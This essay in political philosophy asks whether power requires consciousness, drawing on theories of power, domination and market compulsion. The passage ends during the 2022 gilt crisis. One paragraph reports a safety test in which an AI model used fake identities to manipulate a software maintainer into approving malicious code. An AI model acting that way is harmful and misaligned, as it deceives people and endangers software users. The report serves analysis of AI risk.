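# Does power require consciousness? Markets, corporations, algorithms and AI compared

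## What do power, agency, intention and consciousness mean?

Power, in social and political theory, is roughly the ability to bring things about, and especially to shape what other people do or which options they have. The usual examples are people and groups of people: a monarch, an employer, a parliament. Markets, corporations and computer programs also shape people's lives. A fall in the price of coffee can force a farmer off the land. A bank's lending rules affect who can buy a house on a given street. A recommender algorithm is a program that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting the user's response, and it strongly influences which videos a teenager comes across. Few people think that a market, a bank or a recommender algorithm feels anything.

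One might suppose that an artificial intelligence (AI) could not hold power unless it were conscious. The cases above suggest an argument to the contrary:

1. Markets, firms and algorithms have power over people.
2. Markets, firms and algorithms are not conscious.
3. So power does not require consciousness.
4. So an AI system's lack of consciousness would not show that it cannot have power.

"Everything that has power is conscious" is false if even one thing has power without being conscious, so the argument against it needs only one counterexample from among markets, corporations and algorithms. Even if corporations turned out to be conscious and markets turned out to have no power, a ranking program could still be that counterexample.

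The conclusion removes one reason to deny that AI could have power, but gives no reason to believe that AI has any. Something without experiences can lack power for other reasons, as a brick does. Someone can accept all four steps and still hold that no AI system has power today, that none will ever seek it, and that the technology is harmless.

Even so, the conclusion would be useful, because the question of AI consciousness is unsettled. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026), a book-length survey of the debate, cites a 2024 poll of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, thinks engineers will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone can settle the matter. If power depended on consciousness, we would also have to wait to find out whether AI has power.

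### Consciousness

A thing has "phenomenal consciousness" if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that thing. Schwitzgebel defines the term by examples, such as the sting of a pinched hand or a tune hummed silently. He contrasts these with the visual processing that extracts an object's shape from light on the retina, a process that also happens in the mind but that nobody feels. Researchers do not agree on how to test for experience or on what its function is.

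In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes experience from access consciousness, which people easily mistake for it. He calls a mental state *access-conscious* when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states.

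Block's main illustration is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess reliably when an experimenter asks whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They do not use the information to plan or act unprompted. Block argues that these patients lack access to the information as well as experience of it, so the missing access could explain the failure by itself. Their case therefore doesn't show that experience is what makes information usable. He then imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself and simply knows that there is a line, as some people just know what time it is, without any visual experience of it. Block argues that this description makes sense, though he does not claim that such patients exist, and apparently they do not.

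The four-step argument is about experience only, because if "conscious" meant access-conscious, the second premise would be false, at least of firms. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, the philosopher Christian List (2015) holds that an organisation can certainly be aware of things. The FBI, for example, can be aware of a fact in an investigation in the sense that it holds the fact explicitly and can retrieve and report it. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, regards something like access consciousness as trivially present in most recent AI systems.

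Not everyone will accept the separation. Block concedes that reductionists, who think experience is nothing more than some function, might well identify experience with access. For them, an organisation with rich enough awareness might already have all the consciousness there is.

### Agency and intention

Agency is acting on representations of the world in ways that serve goals. List defines an agent by function, without mentioning feeling. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent its goals, and a capacity to pursue those goals in light of how things are. Cats and robots qualify, and so do courts and companies if their procedures give them stable aims and beliefs. The shoppers in a supermarket do not collectively qualify, because nothing organises them into a single point of view.

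Other accounts define agency more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception in philosophy ties agency to intentional action, though beings incapable of intentional action also seem able to show genuine agency. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, hold that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings and have norms that come from its own conditions of existence. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied those conditions to large language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

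An intention is narrower than a goal. It is a plan or aim that guides an action toward a particular effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intending to finish an article by the end of the month, typing with the further intention of writing a sentence, and typing intentionally. Philosophers have long debated what unites these. Elizabeth Anscombe, as Fourie summarises her, holds that an action is intentional when one can ask "Why?" and be given the agent's reasons. Donald Davidson holds that those reasons are a belief and a favourable attitude which together cause the action. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of incomplete plans that organise what people do over time and with one another.

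On Bratman's account, a company with a five-year plan could plausibly have intentions. Manuel Velasquez, a critic of corporate agency whose view Fourie also sets out, would disagree. He holds that real intentions exist in a conscious mind, and that groups have them only "as if", by analogy or legal convention. This is a problem for the four-step argument, because if power requires intention and intention requires consciousness, then power requires consciousness. Anyone who agrees with Velasquez has to give up either the argument or the idea that power requires intention.

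### Power to and power over

Theorists disagree about whether power means an ability to do something (*power to*) or a hold over somebody (*power over*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) summarizes the main positions. Thomas Hobbes described power as a person's present means to obtain some future good, which is power to. Max Weber described it as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, and Robert Dahl as A's getting B to do something that B would not otherwise do, which are both power over. Some theorists treat power over as a kind of power to, and others think the two are different concepts. Pansardi (2011) argues in *'Power to' and 'Power over'* that they are two aspects of a single concept of social power.

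The argument concerns power over others, which is the capacity to determine or restrict what they do or which options they have. Nobody doubts that computers have the power to do things, but it is disputed whether something without experience can have power over people in the way that an employer or an official does. Because power over others is a capacity, something can have it without using it, as Steven Lukes came to stress in his later work.

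Weber's definition is hard to apply to a market, because a market has no will to carry out. Dahl's is easier to extend to markets, since a rise in the price of petrol does get people to drive less. On systemic conceptions, power includes the ways a social system gives different people different capacities and so sets what is possible for each of them. A market easily qualifies in this sense. The first premise depends in large part on which of these conceptions deserves the name "power".

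### Six cases

The table applies the terms to six things. "Goals" means goals in List's functional sense, and "experience" means phenomenal consciousness.

| Case | Effects on people | Goals | Intentions | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | large | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | slight | disputed | no | no |
| Market | large | none of its own | none of its own | none of its own, though its participants have experiences |
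| Corporation | large | yes, on the functional definition | disputed | probably not, but disputed |
| Chess program | slight | probably, but disputed | disputed | probably not, but disputed |
| Person | varies | yes | yes | yes |

Power requires more than having effects. A storm can close a road and ruin a harvest, and so restrict what people can do, but it holds power over them only in a figurative sense. *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, by the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, draws a similar distinction between a glacier, whose movement follows from the forces on it, and a swarm of insects, which adapts to its surroundings. If having effects were enough, storms and glaciers would have power, and it would be trivial to show that power doesn't require consciousness. Anyone who claims that markets have power therefore has to say what a market has that a storm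 lacks. One plausible answer is that a market works through rules, positions and incentives among people.

*Agents and Devices* (2018) compares two descriptions of a system, one as an agent pursuing a goal and one as a device following a rule, and favors the simpler. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" is not useful, because it does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a harder case because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

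Other tests give firmer answers. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent if it would change its behaviour on learning that its actions had different consequences. An existing thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if the heater worked differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would change. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also places a thermostat below the minimum for agency, because it only compares the current temperature with its setting and does not appraise whether the difference matters.

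Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer makes. The observer must decide where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. If these choices are loose enough, even a rock has a goal. The argument is philosophical, and they have not yet proved it formally. If they are right, every entry in the "goals" column depends on the observer's choices. The same seems unlikely for the "experience" column, because whether a person is in pain does not seem to depend on where an onlooker draws the boundaries.

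It makes more sense to attribute goals to a chess program than to a thermostat. *Agents and Devices* gives the example of a network that plays Go. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. The same is true of a strong chess program. But by the test of Kenton and colleagues, a program that has finished its training and no longer adapts is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. Whether AI systems are conscious can be unclear even under a single theory. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a system integrates information. Schwitzgebel reads it as implying that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious, while VanRullen reads it as ruling out consciousness in neural networks that run on conventional silicon chips.

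A market has great power over people without having a goal, whereas a chess program has something like a goal but almost no power over anyone. Hayles describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs each set a price based on the other's. One charged 1.27 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.998 times the first one's. Every round raised both prices by about 27%, and within ten days a book called *The Making of a Fly* had gone from $199 to more than $23 million. Neither rule was designed to reach that price. Presumably this did little harm, but prices that people have to pay can also result from rules whose combined effect no one chose.

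### Where the argument can fail

A critic could follow Weber and argue that only actors have power. On this view, a market or an algorithm merely has effects, as a storm does, and the people who own, regulate and program these systems have the power. Even Michel Foucault, whom many readers associate with power that has no owner, once wrote that talk of structures presupposes that "certain persons exercise power over others". The objection is strong against markets. It is weaker against corporations, because on List's account they are actors, with aims and beliefs that economists rely on to explain what firms do. To deny that corporations have power, the critic would also need Velasquez's claim that their intentions are not real.

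Alternatively, she can deny that the systems are unconscious. Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because it meets any standard loose enough to include small mammals and intelligent aliens. List tentatively replied, based on integrated information theory, that group agents lack experience. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, finds that reply too quick and argues that groups could in principle integrate information to the degree the theory requires. Few people will want to rely heavily on the claim that the United States is conscious.

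A less exotic version of the same objection is probably better. Markets and corporations depend on conscious people. Without buyers who want things, no price would move, and without employees who carry out orders, no policy would take effect. Perhaps the power of markets and corporations comes from their members' minds. If so, these examples show that the *holder* of power need not be conscious, but not that power could exist with no consciousness anywhere in the system. Ranking algorithms are slightly better evidence for that, since no person decides each ranking, but people still build them and respond to them. If an AI system did its work with hardly any people involved, its power would be much harder to attribute to human minds.

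Finally, the critic can accept everything about markets and firms but deny that it carries over to AI, because the word "power" may change its meaning. A market constrains people through prices and incentives, whereas the worry about AI is often that a system might pursue an aim against human resistance, which is much closer to Weber's definition. This second kind of power might require experience even if the first does not. Corporations, if they are agents, are closer to AI in this respect than markets are. The difference may also support the argument, because some AI systems look more like Weber's actor than any market does. Fourie describes a test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code.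 In Dahl's terms, A was trying to get B to do something that B would not otherwise have done. An attempt falls short of power, but this one could be described without settling whether the model felt anything.

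## Can power exist when nobody intends its effects?

Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects. By that definition markets have no power, because they have no intentions. But the definition also excludes cases that almost everyone would call power. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh (2025) imagines a devout tyrant who aims only to carry out his religious adviser's directives. The tyrant is indifferent to his subjects and never thinks about how his orders affect them, though their well-being depends entirely on those orders. If he ruins them, he does so unintentionally, so Russell's definition would not count their ruin as an exercise of his power.

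Weber defines power in terms of an actor's chance of carrying out his will. This covers power that nobody is using, but it leaves out side effects. A careless housing official may make hundreds of families worse off without wanting to, and because he didn't will their loss, it doesn't show that he has power in Weber's sense.

Dahl's formula, on which A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do, mentions neither will nor intention. Taken literally, it lets in too much, storms included. A would-be leader who orders a crowd to march and meets a loud refusal has also got people to do something they would not otherwise have done, but as Abizadeh points out, she has failed to exercise power. So A has to be an actor, and A has to favour the result in some way. The formula also leaves out too much. Suppose three gangsters threaten a shopkeeper when any two of the threats would have been enough.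 None of the three made a difference, so by Dahl's test none of them had power over him. (Abizadeh's own example has three assassins pushing a car off a cliff when two could have managed it.)

Pablo Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, still ties power to the will but doesn't require the holder to intend every effect. He holds that an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The tyrant qualifies under this definition because he could spare his subjects if he chose to. The person subject to power need not make any choice. Gilabert disagrees here with the philosopher Rainer Forst, who thinks that power works by changing other people's reasons, and that a dictator who shoots a dissident therefore shows that his power has broken down. Gilabert counts shooting people as a clear example of power.

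Gilabert holds, however, that only an intentional agent can have power. Unions, parties, armies and states can qualify, but he denies that social structures can. He regards a property system as a result of past actions and relationships. It gives employers an advantage over workers who have no other way to support themselves, and the resulting power belongs to the employers. He wants the concept of power to help people work out what they ought to do, so it must identify those who could act differently.

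### Responsible people and remediable constraints

In their dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?*, the political scientist Hayward and the sociologist Lukes agree that power is more than conscious and intentional action, but disagree about whether somebody always holds it.

Lukes thinks power can exist without intent. For him, the powerful are the people and organisations who can reasonably be held responsible for limits on others' freedom. They may never use their power, may not intend its effects, and may exercise it by doing nothing. His example is the lack of decent, affordable housing for poor and black residents of older American cities. A landlord who turns away black applicants clearly has power. On Lukes's account, an honest official also has power if his routine decisions could have eased the shortage, even if he has never noticed the problem. But insofar as the shortage results from the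 separate choices of renters, buyers, lenders and planners, none of whom could have controlled the outcome, Lukes attributes it to structure rather than power.

Hayward objects that this leaves out much of what is wrong with the housing market. Middle-class white families left cities for suburbs with lower taxes and better services, and industry left too. Their departures eroded the cities' tax base, though hardly anyone intended this and few people would blame a family for moving. She therefore speaks of power wherever a social constraint on freedom is significant, unequal and remediable, whoever created it. This excludes storms, which are not social in origin.

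Hayward's history of mortgage lending describes how power held by identifiable people can become a constraint that no identifiable person holds. From the New Deal to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new American housing. Less than two percent of those mortgages went to African Americans. Lukes's account fits that period well, since particular officials wrote the rules. But the programme also gave white homeowners a financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods exclusive. Hayward writes that by 2008 no government agency still discriminated in mortgage lending, but the inequality persisted because homeowners and local governments were protecting property values and tax receipts.

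Lukes does not dispute this history, but he worries that powerful people will use "the system" as an excuse. He argues that having power means being able either to act or not to act, so someone who has no real alternative only passes on what the structure determines. People often disagree about whether someone has an alternative. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution state and local officials are the first to respond. But Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, sent food, water and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request.

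Lukes's and Hayward's positions are closer than they look. Lukes concedes that people who could help to remedy a constraint are to that extent responsible, and so powerful, even if they did nothing to cause it. If a constraint is remediable, then presumably somebody could remedy it. The remaining hard case is a constraint that only a great many people acting together could remove, when they have no organisation through which to act. Lukes would call that structure and Hayward would call it power, and to that extent they disagree only about a word. Hayward calls it power because people may share a political duty to change an arrangement even when none of them is at fault.

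The title of the dialogue alludes to a scene in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. A man on a tractor is about to knock down a tenant farmer's house, and the farmer threatens to shoot him. The driver replies that he would lose his job if he refused, and that if the farmer kills him, another driver will soon replace him. His orders come from the bank. The farmer then proposes to go after the bank's president and directors, but the driver has heard that the bank gets orders from the East to make the land show a profit or close, and he says there may be nobody to shoot.

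Lukes would presumably tell the farmer to keep looking for someone who could have prevented the eviction. The driver could refuse, but his refusal would not save the house, so he has little power over whether it stands. The directors have more if they could have let the tenants stay without ruining the bank, and legislators who could have halted evictions have more still. If none of these people could have changed the outcome, Lukes would have to say that the farmer lost his home to structure and not to power. Hayward could find power here without identifying such a person, because losing a home is a significant constraint, it falls on tenants and not on investors, and different laws on land and credit could have prevented it. Neither Lukes nor Hayward would need to know whether the bank feels anything to reach these judgments.

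### What "structural power" means

Theorists use "structural power" to mean several things. Guzzini's *Structural power* (1993) distinguishes three of these meanings in the study of international relations.

*Indirect institutional power* is the ability to get one's way by changing the rules under which others act. Stephen Krasner called this "meta-power" and found it in poorer countries' attempts to change the international institutions through which they dealt with richer ones. The effects are indirect but intended, so a theorist who agrees with Weber can accept this kind of power.

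*Nonintentional power* also belongs to agents, but they do not aim at its effects and may be unaware of them. Guzzini borrows Pierre Hassner's image of elephants that trample the grass whether they are making love or war. Guzzini's example is the European currency crisis of September 1992. German reunification had caused inflation, and the German central bank raised interest rates to control it. The higher rates helped trigger speculative attacks on the pound and the lira. Decisions that looked domestic to Germans forced adjustments on people elsewhere in Europe.

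Guzzini argues that anyone who limits power to intended effects has to treat the falling pound as bad luck for the British, or as a fact of their environment like the weather. That seems wrong, because the Germans could have chosen another policy. To cover such cases, he uses Peter Morriss's definition of power as a capacity to bring things about, which people can have without knowing it.

*Impersonal power* does not originate with any actor. It can arise when the ordinary working of a market or an institution favours people in certain positions. It can also arise from shared assumptions. If everybody thinks an arrangement is natural, nobody needs to defend it, and people may not think to question it. Politicians can use a national flag to rally support, for instance, but none of them controls what it means to people.

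Guzzini recognises all of these effects but reserves "power" for what agents can bring about, intentionally or not, and calls the impersonal effects "governance". He does this partly because theorists of impersonal power tend to infer power from benefit. A free rider benefits from a system while remaining at its mercy, and it would be odd to call him powerful. Guzzini objects equally to attributing the advantages of well-placed people to luck, since people's daily practices maintain those positions. He admits that his terminology is a convention and that he could have followed Michel Foucault in reserving "power" for the impersonal effects.

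As Guzzini uses the terms, markets govern people without having power over them, so the case for power without consciousness would have to rest on corporations instead.

### Power without action

Abizadeh places what he calls *elicitory power* between deliberate action and luck. It is the power to get what one wants without doing anything to bring it about. He imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes. They kill a police officer who is building a case against him before he has heard of the investigation. The godfather did not act, and he could not have intended a killing he knew nothing about, but it would be strange to conclude that he is less powerful than a boss who has to give orders. In another version, the godfather is bedridden and can no longer punish anyone, but the henchmen serve him out of habit, so his power does not have to consist in a hidden threat.

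Elicitory power is *structural* when an agent has it because of their position in society. If a government keeps corporate taxes low because it fears that a giant corporation will leave, the corporation's owner has this kind of power without making any threat.

Abizadeh distinguishes such power from good fortune by asking whether outcomes would change if the agent's preferences changed. Someone with a reliable supply of clean water benefits from the pipes, but this doesn't give her power, because the pipes would still deliver water if she came to prefer kombucha. The godfather does have power, because his henchmen would have done something else if he had wanted something else.

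The test gives a less convincing answer in Abizadeh's most ambitious case. A small business owner cannot leave the country for family reasons. Hundreds of similar owners can, so the government keeps taxes low. He wants low taxes too, but his wishes play no part in causing them. Abizadeh says this owner has structural power. If businesses came to need educated workers, the small owners would all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes to please the owners who can leave. If the immobile owner alone changed his mind, taxes would stay the same. Keith Dowding, whom Abizadeh is arguing against, calls advantages like this "systematic luck", and that description seems at least as good here as Abizadeh's.

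Abizadeh's theory does not attribute power to the market itself, because a market has no preferences that outcomes could track, and he explicitly sets aside the power of structures as a separate subject. But under his theory, an agent can have power over an outcome without intending it, acting to produce it, or even knowing about it.

### Does domination need a dominator?

Republican political theorists (unrelated to the American party) treat domination as the opposite of freedom. A person is dominated when subject to a power that can interfere with them and that they cannot check. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) accordingly define a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, even if the master never interferes and has no wish to, because the slave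 can act as he chooses only as long as the master remains well disposed.

Domination in this sense requires an agent, but not a bad intention. Lovett and Pettit distinguish several ways people can jointly affect things. Shoppers who move prices without coordinating are a mere multitude, while people who join a boycott temporarily share a purpose. A corporation can dominate because its decision procedures give it an enduring will, and a state can dominate too. Structures dominate only "in a derived sense", by making it possible for some people to dominate others. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) accepts that domination matters only insofar as its victims are natural persons, but this leaves open what can dominate them.

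Others think that structures themselves dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces the idea to critics of industrial capitalism. A woman looking for work who owns no land or tools can turn down any particular employer, but not all of them. No employer dominates her yet, because none has a hold over her, but she has to find one who will. Alex Gourevitch calls her condition structural domination. *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism* makes the related argument that capitalism gives owners the power to dominate non-owners, whatever the owners are like and however fairly they acquired their property. In this argument, though, the owners are still the ones with the power.

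Dorothea Gädeke (2019) discusses an armed mugger who has uncontrolled power over his victim for a few minutes, yet does not seem to dominate him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, the mugger has just escaped from slavery and his victim is an elderly slaveholder. If domination is only the ability to interfere at will, the escaped slave dominates the slaveholder. Gädeke would say that he has merely opportunistic power, because she thinks domination depends on laws and norms that give people unequal standing. Those norms can dominate a person even when no particular individual is in a position to.

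Defenders of the agent-based view reply that norms and property laws make domination possible but do not dominate anyone. They also have a reason to resist widening the idea: if every arrangement that limits people's choices dominates them, then everybody is always dominated and nobody has grounds for complaint. Their own theory faces the same difficulty, however, because any group of bystanders could in principle gang up on a passer-by. Lovett and Pettit therefore need a principled way to exclude groups that might form but haven't.

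The woman looking for work seems to be a problem for the agent-based view. Employers in general are a multitude with no will, so the view's defenders can say only that she is very likely to be dominated soon. Gourevitch's claim that she is already unfree looks more plausible. The slaveholder is a problem too, although defenders can reply that one encounter at gunpoint matters little compared with a lifetime in which the law is on the slaveholder's side.

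### Is consciousness needed?

| Account | What can hold the power | Must the holder intend the effect? | Can a market hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | anyone who produces intended effects | yes | no |
| Weber | an actor with a will | it must be part of the actor's will | no |
| Dahl | an actor who changes what others do | the formula does not require it | no, if A must be an actor |
| Gilabert | an intentional agent, including a group | no, but the agent must be able to control the outcome at will | no |
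| Lukes | people and organisations one can hold responsible | no | no |
| Hayward | agents and social structures | no | yes |
| Guzzini | agents | no | no, but it can "govern" |
| Abizadeh | an agent with preferences | no | no |
| Lovett and Pettit, on domination | an agent, including a group | no, but the agent must be able to interfere voluntarily | only in a derived sense |
| Gädeke, on domination | agents and structures of unequal standing | no | possibly, if it rests on unequal standing |

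None of these accounts lists conscious experience as a condition. To show that power requires consciousness, someone would have to argue that one of the listed conditions (a will, an intention, a preference or responsibility) requires consciousness.

A will does not seem to require consciousness, at least as Lovett and Pettit use the word. They ascribe an enduring will to a corporation because it can make decisions in an open-ended range of situations, guided by its purposes and its representations of how to achieve them, which is agency in the functional sense. Gilabert says explicitly that the choices and intentions behind power need not be conscious. Abizadeh describes a charismatic prophet whose admirers fulfil her wishes before she is conscious of them.

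These remarks don't show that something with no experience at all can have wishes, because a person with unconscious wishes is still a conscious being. Velasquez, who reserves real intentions for conscious minds, could grant that the prophet has unconscious wishes and still say that a company has none. Abizadeh even describes the states that guide intentional action as "subjective", which might suggest experience. But his test for power is only whether outcomes vary with preferences. It would give the same result for a company that favours low taxes, if a company can favour anything.

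The critic has a stronger argument from responsibility, which matters most for Lukes. When we blame people, we often expect them to feel guilt or remorse. If only a conscious being can feel guilt, and only a being capable of guilt can be morally responsible, then moral responsibility requires consciousness. But Lukes also counts political responsibility, which can come with an office regardless of who caused the problem, and he allows that organisations can be powerful. Requiring guilt would also have the awkward consequence that a machine incapable of guilt would have no power in Lukes's sense, because nobody could hold it responsible. This would be true even if it pursued a goal, overcame people's efforts to stop it and severely restricted them. Only people who could have prevented the harm could have power in that case.

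Whether that consequence is acceptable depends on why people want a concept of power. Hayward and Lukes take up Morriss's answer that people want to know who can affect their interests, whom to praise or blame, and how much freedom a society gives its members. Of these purposes, only praise and blame give any obvious reason to ask whether the holder of power has experiences. A government deciding whether to keep corporate taxes low needs to know how corporations will respond if taxes rise, and it can find that out without a theory of consciousness.

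## How do markets control people when nobody is in charge?

Suppose ten bakeries in a town sell the same loaf for 1.00, and each loaf costs 0.97 to make, wages included. A bakery that sells a thousand loaves a day earns 30. One owner thinks her bakers deserve more and gives them a rise, which increases her cost to 1.02 a loaf. If she keeps her price at 1.00, she loses 20 a day. If she charges 1.05 to get her old margin back, most of her customers will go to the other nine bakeries. Before long she has to reverse the rise or close.

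Nobody in the town intends to hold bakers' wages down. The customers want cheap bread, and the other nine owners may wish her well and even want to pay more themselves. But the same calculation applies to each of them, so each can truthfully tell his bakers that he cannot afford a rise like hers.

The example depends on its numbers. A raise costing 0.02 a loaf would have left the owner with a small profit, so she has some discretion, and refusing even that would be her own choice. Higher wages might also pay for themselves by keeping experienced bakers, and some customers might pay extra to a good employer. Competition stops her only when she can no longer absorb or recover the cost, which in this town happens at 0.03 a loaf.

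If all ten bakeries give the larger rise together, every loaf costs 1.02 and every shop can charge 1.05. People might buy slightly less bread, but no bakery loses customers to another for having paid its workers more. The owners could do this by agreement, or the town could do it for them with a minimum wage. (An eleventh bakery just outside the town could still undercut them all.)

### Price signals and competitive selection

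The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gives the classic account of how prices coordinate strangers, using tin as its example. If a tin mine closes, sellers have more buyers than metal, so they raise their prices. Manufacturers who can easily use another material switch to it, while those who need tin pay the higher price. The switching raises the price of the substitute, so its other users start to economise too. Thousands of people adjust their plans to the shortage, though most of them never heard about the mine and nobody planned the overall response.

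Prices guide only people who pay attention to them, but competitive selection also works on people who ignore them. Suppose ten bakery owners set wages by throwing dice. Those who throw low numbers make a profit and can open a second shop, while those who throw high numbers run out of money. A visitor a few years later finds that nearly every bakery pays low wages and may conclude that bakery owners are shrewd. Armen Alchian made this argument about firms in general in 1950. He imagined travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, not knowing that only one road has petrol stations. The next day, only the travellers on that road are still driving.

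In practice, selection among firms is weak. A rich firm can lose money for years, and a firm without rivals may never be subject to selection at all. But where selection does operate, it can produce a pattern that no owner planned or even understood.

### Marx and mute compulsion

Karl Marx described a historical counterpart to the bakeries in *Capital Volume One*. He drew on official inquiries into London's baking trade, where about three-quarters of the master bakers sold bread below the full price. One of their full-priced competitors complained that they survived by cheating the public and getting 18 hours' work out of their men for 12 hours' wages. Marx thought that competition drove such overwork by confronting each capitalist with "external coercive laws", and that it did not, on the whole, depend on the individual capitalist's good or ill will.

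His best evidence is in a footnote. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to restrict children's work. They said they deplored the existing conditions but that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. A few years later, the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn did agree to shorten their hours for a fixed period, and the richer firms used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it.

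Other employers in the same inquiries also blamed competition, but less convincingly. The managing director of Cammell's steelworks said that banning night work by children and young people would amount to closing the works, yet boys under 18 made up little more than 6% of the workforce. Marx openly scorns such claims. An employer who could afford a change has an incentive to say that competition rules it out, and Lukes has the same worry about people who blame "the system". The potters are more believable because they were asking Parliament to restrict them too.

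Marx called the pressure on workers "the mute compulsion of economic relations". Mau (2021) builds a theory of power on this phrase in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*. He argues that most accounts of why capitalism persists rely on violence or ideology. Violence threatens people's bodies and ideology shapes their beliefs, while economic power acts on their surroundings. If people own no land or tools and can get food only by buying it, they will look for work because they need to eat, even if no employer threatens or persuades them.

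This is the position of Gourevitch's job seeker, who can turn down any one employer but not all of them. Mau distinguishes the "vertical" relation between owners and workers from the "horizontal" relation among competing sellers. Owners have power over workers, but competition also compels the owners, so he concludes that the power of capital is more than the power of capitalists. He calls this power impersonal because it belongs to a social logic rather than a group of people, and because it does not tie workers to a particular employer. He adds that some of its expressions, such as price movements, are not anyone's act, and that it acts on people's environment without addressing them.

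Mau also describes how the pressure can renew itself. When business expands, employers compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages cut into profits, so firms expand more slowly and hire fewer people. The unemployed then compete with those who still have jobs, who become easier to replace and therefore easier to discipline. Wages fall and expansion can start again, without any employer having to decide that unemployment would be useful.

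Mau does not think the market could do all this alone. Conquest and dispossession first separated people from the land, and he holds that the state's capacity for violence still upholds property. That history doesn't undermine his claim about the present, because a pressure that people created by force can continue after the force has mostly stopped. Inequality in American housing, for example, continued after officials stopped discriminating in mortgage lending.

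### Lindblom's prison

The political scientist Charles Lindblom applied a similar idea to governments in "The Market as Prison" (1982). Farrelly (2007) gives an example in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. No party offers to double the minimum wage overnight, even though many voters might like the idea, because employers would lay people off and investors would move their money abroad. A government can forbid a company to dump waste in a river, but in a market economy it has to induce people to invest or hire more workers because it cannot order them to. So a reform that makes business less attractive is automatically punished by lost jobs or a sluggish economy.

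What Lindblom calls "punishment" doesn't require anyone who wants to punish. A manager who cancels a new factory because it would no longer be profitable may have no opinion about the minister who changed the rules. If enough managers do the same, the minister loses the next election. For this reason, Lindblom thought that no market society could be fully democratic, although he also observed that democratic states had arisen only alongside markets.

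Doubling the minimum wage is an extreme case. Governments often raise it by less without a collapse in employment, just as the baker could have afforded 0.02. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) concludes from a formal model that almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment, given the right taxes and transfers. The theory that capital dictates policy is therefore false in a static sense.

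Suppose a business owner has £100 of profit and can earn 5% by reinvesting it for a year. The government takes 40% of whatever owners withdraw from their businesses to spend. If she withdraws the money today, she keeps £60. If she reinvests it and withdraws the resulting £105 next year, she keeps £63. She still earns 5% by waiting, as she would without the tax, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less.

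Now suppose the tax doesn't exist yet, but everybody expects it next year. The owner can take out £100 today and keep it all, or reinvest it and end up with £63, so she will take the money out. Przeworski and Wallerstein found this dynamic constraint, in which a policy that would not reduce investment once in force can reduce it while people are waiting for it. A newly elected government may face a slump before its programme has begun, and may abandon a plan that would have worked.

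This result weakens Lindblom's argument without refuting it. Well-designed taxes offer governments a way out of the prison he describes, but governments have trouble introducing them because investors respond to the taxes they expect. A government that could act overnight, or that investors did not anticipate, would have more freedom.

### Two reversals

Bond markets react to expectations much faster than factories do. A government bond is a loan to the state that investors can sell to one another. If a bond pays £4 a year and sells for £100, its yield is about 4%. If holders rush to sell and the price drops to £80, the same £4 gives a new buyer a yield of about 5%, and the government has to offer roughly that much on its next loan.

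On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the finance minister in Liz Truss's new British government, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts. He planned to borrow the money and published no independent forecast of the effects. The yield on thirty-year British government bonds, called gilts, rose from below 4% before the announcement to above 5% on 28 September, a very large move for such a bond in so few days. The Bank of England then promised to buy long-dated gilts, and the yield fell by about a percentage point the same day.

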